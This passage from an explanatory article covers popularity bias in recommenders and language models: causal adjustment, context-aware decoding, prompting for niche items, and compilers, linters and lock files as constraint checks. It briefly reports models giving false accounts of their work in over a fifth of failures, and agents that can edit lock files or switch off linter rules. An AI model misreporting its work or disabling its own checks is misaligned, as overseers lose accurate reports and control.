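$$m_{ui}\, g_i\, h_u - c\, g_i\, h_u = (m_{ui} - c)\, g_i\, h_u$$

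In the paper's example, a user is more interested in a basketball than an iPhone, but the training data contain far more interactions with iPhones. The numbers below are invented and leave out $h_u$, which is the same for both items.

| | iPhone | Basketball |
|---|---:|---:|
| Match | 2 | 3 |
| Popularity factor | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary score | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Score after subtraction, with $c = 1$ | 0.9 | 1.0 |

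The adjustment puts the basketball first. But the popularity factor is still in the formula, so the subtraction doesn't remove popularity's influence completely. If $c$ is larger than the match, the score becomes negative and greater popularity lowers it further. Designers have to find a good value of $c$ by trial, and for one system the best was 29.

In Wei and colleagues' tests, causal adjustment beat both inverse propensity weighting and a popularity penalty. On film ratings, a basic system found at least one correct item among 20 suggestions for 5.8 per cent of users. The rate was 4.1 per cent with weighting, 5.1 per cent with the penalty and 14.0 per cent with causal adjustment. Every item had an equal chance of inclusion in the test data, which favours systems that recommend popular items less often. This can't explain the whole gain, because on a set of news articles the adjusted systems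 recommended the most popular articles less often but reached a larger share of the readers those articles suited. That share rose more for the most popular articles than for any other group.

*Causal Intervention for Leveraging Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2021) instead describes a method that removes the distorting effect of popularity during training, then adds back a chosen amount when the system makes recommendations. For example, a shop could add back an item's forecast popularity. This is closer to what an assistant needs, because popularity is useful until the user states a preference.

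### Subtracting the default while writing

Context-aware decoding applies a similar subtraction to a language model. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced it to make models rely more on documents in the prompt. The software runs the model twice at each step, once with the document and once without it, and strengthens whatever the document changed. With an instruction $c$ in place of the document, the new probability of each token is

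$$\tilde{P}(y_t) \propto \frac{P(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t})^{1+\alpha}}{P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{\alpha}}$$

where $x$ is the rest of the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $\alpha$ is the weight of the subtraction. (Dividing probabilities is the same as subtracting their logarithms.)

In the Fortran example, the model chooses Fortran 2 per cent of the time without the instruction and 29 per cent with it. If we treat the whole program as one choice and set $\alpha = 1$, Fortran gets $0.29^2/0.02 = 4.2$ and Python gets $0.71^2/0.98 = 0.51$. Fortran's share is then 89 per cent. The log-odds model gives the same result for any prior $p$ and instruction strength $s$:

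$$\ln\frac{\tilde{c}}{1-\tilde{c}} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + (1+\alpha)\,s$$

where $\tilde{c}$ is the new compliance rate. Context-aware decoding thus multiplies the strength of the instruction and leaves the prior alone. When the user states no constraint, $s$ is 0 and nothing changes. The table compares this with logit adjustment, showing how often the model would write Fortran.

| Correction | User asks for Fortran | User names no language |
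|---|---:|---:|
| None | 29% | 2% |
| Logit adjustment with $\tau = 1$ | 95% | 50% |
| Context-aware decoding with $\alpha = 1$ | 89% | 2% |

In theory, context-aware decoding is the best fit of these methods. It also doesn't require knowing how often anything occurs in the training data, because the model's output without the instruction shows the default.

The result depends on the instruction having some effect to multiply. *CONCOR* (2026) uses the same formula to stop models describing things that aren't in an image, and analyses it for two competing tokens. The subtraction favours the correct token only if the added information raised that token's score more than its rival's. If an instruction either works fully or does nothing, as Rana's results partly suggest, then $s$ is 0 in the failures and the subtraction can't help. If forbidding a word makes it more likely, the subtraction amplifies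 that effect.

Strong defaults are also hard to overcome. With a prior of 0.1 per cent and $s = 3$, setting $\alpha = 1$ raises compliance only from 2 to 29 per cent. A larger $\alpha$ would raise it further but would also exaggerate the instruction's other effects. If requests for Fortran tend to precede old-fashioned code, for instance, the program might be more old-fashioned than the user wanted.

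Many versions of the method also discard any token much less probable than the model's first choice, because dividing one tiny probability by another can give a large but meaningless number. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) adds such a rule and notes that the original context-aware decoding had none. This kind of rule might discard the first token of a Fortran program precisely when the default is strongest.

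Shi and colleagues found that their method improved one measure of factual accuracy in LLaMA's summaries by 14.3 per cent and worked especially well when a document contradicted what the model had learned. These results are encouraging, but using a fact from a document is different from writing a long program in a rare language. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) presents a variant meant to avoid making acceptable answers worse.

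Other related methods involve instructions more directly. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey, describes instruction contrastive decoding, which compares a model's predictions under a normal instruction and an altered one to filter out invented content. *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models* (2025) looks for a direction in the internals of Google's older T5 models that separates following an instruction from repeating memorised material, and steers the model along it. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) subtracts a pretrained model's predictions from those of its tuned version and trains other models on the resulting text, which could avoid the need to run two models for every answer. A direct test for overrides would apply the formula to requests for rare languages and old library versions, and include ordinary requests to check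 for side effects.

### Asking for less popular options

The easiest correction is to tell the model to avoid popular items. Lichtenberg and colleagues tested this on film recommendations in 2024, using models that are now several generations old. One prompt asked for films that matched the average popularity of those the user had watched, and another asked for "indie, niche, or less well-known movies". In the table, a bias of 0 means the suggestions were as popular as the user's past films, and the hit rate is the share of users for whom at least one of ten suggestions was correct.

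| Model | Bias, no addition | Bias, match the user | Bias, niche films | Hit rate, no addition | Hit rate, match the user | Hit rate, niche films |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 1 | 0.57 | 0.53 | −0.30 | 5.7% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.38 | 0.18 | −0.39 | 5.4% | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | −0.78 | 6.7% | 5.2% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.34 | −0.97 | 8.1% | 6.5% | 0.5% |

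Asking the model to match the popularity of the user's past films had a modest effect, perhaps because it had to judge how popular each film was. Asking for niche films overcorrected, taking GPT-4's typical suggestion from about 1.5 times as popular as the user's past films to about 0.4 times, and almost none of its suggestions were correct. Accuracy fell partly because models got no credit for suggesting obscure films that weren't in the dataset.

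The models largely followed the request for niche films, so their preference for hits was not hard to overcome. But they could comply by naming any of thousands of films. A model has far fewer ways to comply when a user asks for one particular rare library.

Di Sipio, Di Rocco and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Popularity Bias in Third-Party Library Recommendations Using LLMs*, tried to get Llama models to suggest less common libraries for Java projects. Their prompts for Llama 3 included the instruction "Avoid popular libraries". They then added a popularity penalty, and finally combined the penalty with fine-tuning on library data. In the table, precision is the share of suggestions that matched libraries the projects used, and coverage is the share of the catalogue that the model suggested at least once. Novelty is higher when the correct suggestions are less popular.

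| Llama 3 with | Precision | Recall | Coverage | Novelty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt only | 0.47 | 0.20 | 58% | 40% |
| Prompt and penalty | 0.67 | 0.16 | 40% | 10% |
| Prompt, penalty and fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.17 | 55% | 60% |

The penalty lowered both coverage and novelty, the opposite of its intended effect. The reason may be its formula, which gives each library a score of $1/(\text{popularity rank} + 1)$. If rank 1 is the most popular library, that library gets the highest score. Di Sipio and colleagues describe the rank as the library's usage, which would give popular libraries lower scores as intended, but the results seem to fit the first interpretation better. Fine-tuning raised novelty well above the original level, with little loss of precision. The study never compares the same prompt with and without "Avoid popular libraries", so we can't tell whether that instruction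 had any effect.

General advice also worked poorly when code already used a particular service. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models replaced the service more often when asked to be fair and less often when told which service to keep. Jang and colleagues had somewhat more success adding hints to altered puzzles. The hints told models to follow the instructions as written and did not mention popularity.

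### A requirement is not a taste

A recommender system that suggests ten films can include both hits and obscure titles for someone who likes both, and one bad suggestion does little harm. But a program that is 80 per cent Fortran and 20 per cent Python is useless to someone who needs Fortran. Average popularity and coverage, which designers use to judge recommender systems, could both improve while a language model kept failing to follow individual requests.

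Past behaviour is also a poor guide once the user has stated a requirement. Abdollahpouri et al. and Schirmer et al. use past behaviour to estimate how much each person likes obscure items, but a developer who has asked for Python a hundred times may need Fortran today.

Weighting and logit adjustment require an estimate of how common each option is. Shops have records of every purchase, but the training data of most language models is private, and page views are a poor substitute for rare options. Errors matter most for the rarest options. If an option's true share is 1 in 100,000 and a developer estimates it at 1 in 10,000, each example of that option gets a tenth of the weight it should have.

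Finally, promoting rare options in every case would harm the many people who want the common one. PopDebias, Abdallah and colleagues' correction for multiple-choice questions, has the same drawback because it lowers the probability of popular options even when one of them is right.

### Compilers, linters and version locks

Some constraints need no correction for popularity because ordinary software can enforce them. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, will reject Python if the project expects Fortran. A linter, which checks code against style rules, can report every variable written in snake case when the user wanted camel case. A version lock file records the exact version of each library, so the installer supplies only those versions.

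These checks don't change the model or its behaviour for other users. They also don't rely on the model's account of its work, which was false in more than a fifth of the failures that Tang and colleagues studied. If an agent can see the error message and try again, an override causes a delay instead of a wrong result. In the YUL study, agents nearly always switched to the latest release after the program blocked an older one.

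Each kind of check has gaps. A version lock ensures that code runs with the old version, but a model can still write code for a newer one, and a call to a missing function may go unnoticed until a test reaches that line. A Fortran compiler will accept a program that only starts a Python script. Agents that can edit files may also change the lock file or switch off a linter rule, so developers need to keep the checks out of the agent's control.

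Checks also can't make up for missing ability. Gemma 4 received repeated compiler errors when writing OCaml and often failed to fix them. In such cases, a check at least prevents the model from presenting a Python program as a success, and the agent can report that it couldn't comply.

Someone also has to turn the constraint into a rule that a program can test. This is easy for a language, a version or a naming style. It is much harder for a changed rule in a puzzle, because the checker would need the correct answer under the new rule. If the request is for code that a beginner could follow, a person or another model usually has to judge the result, and a model judge may have the same defaults as the model it checks.
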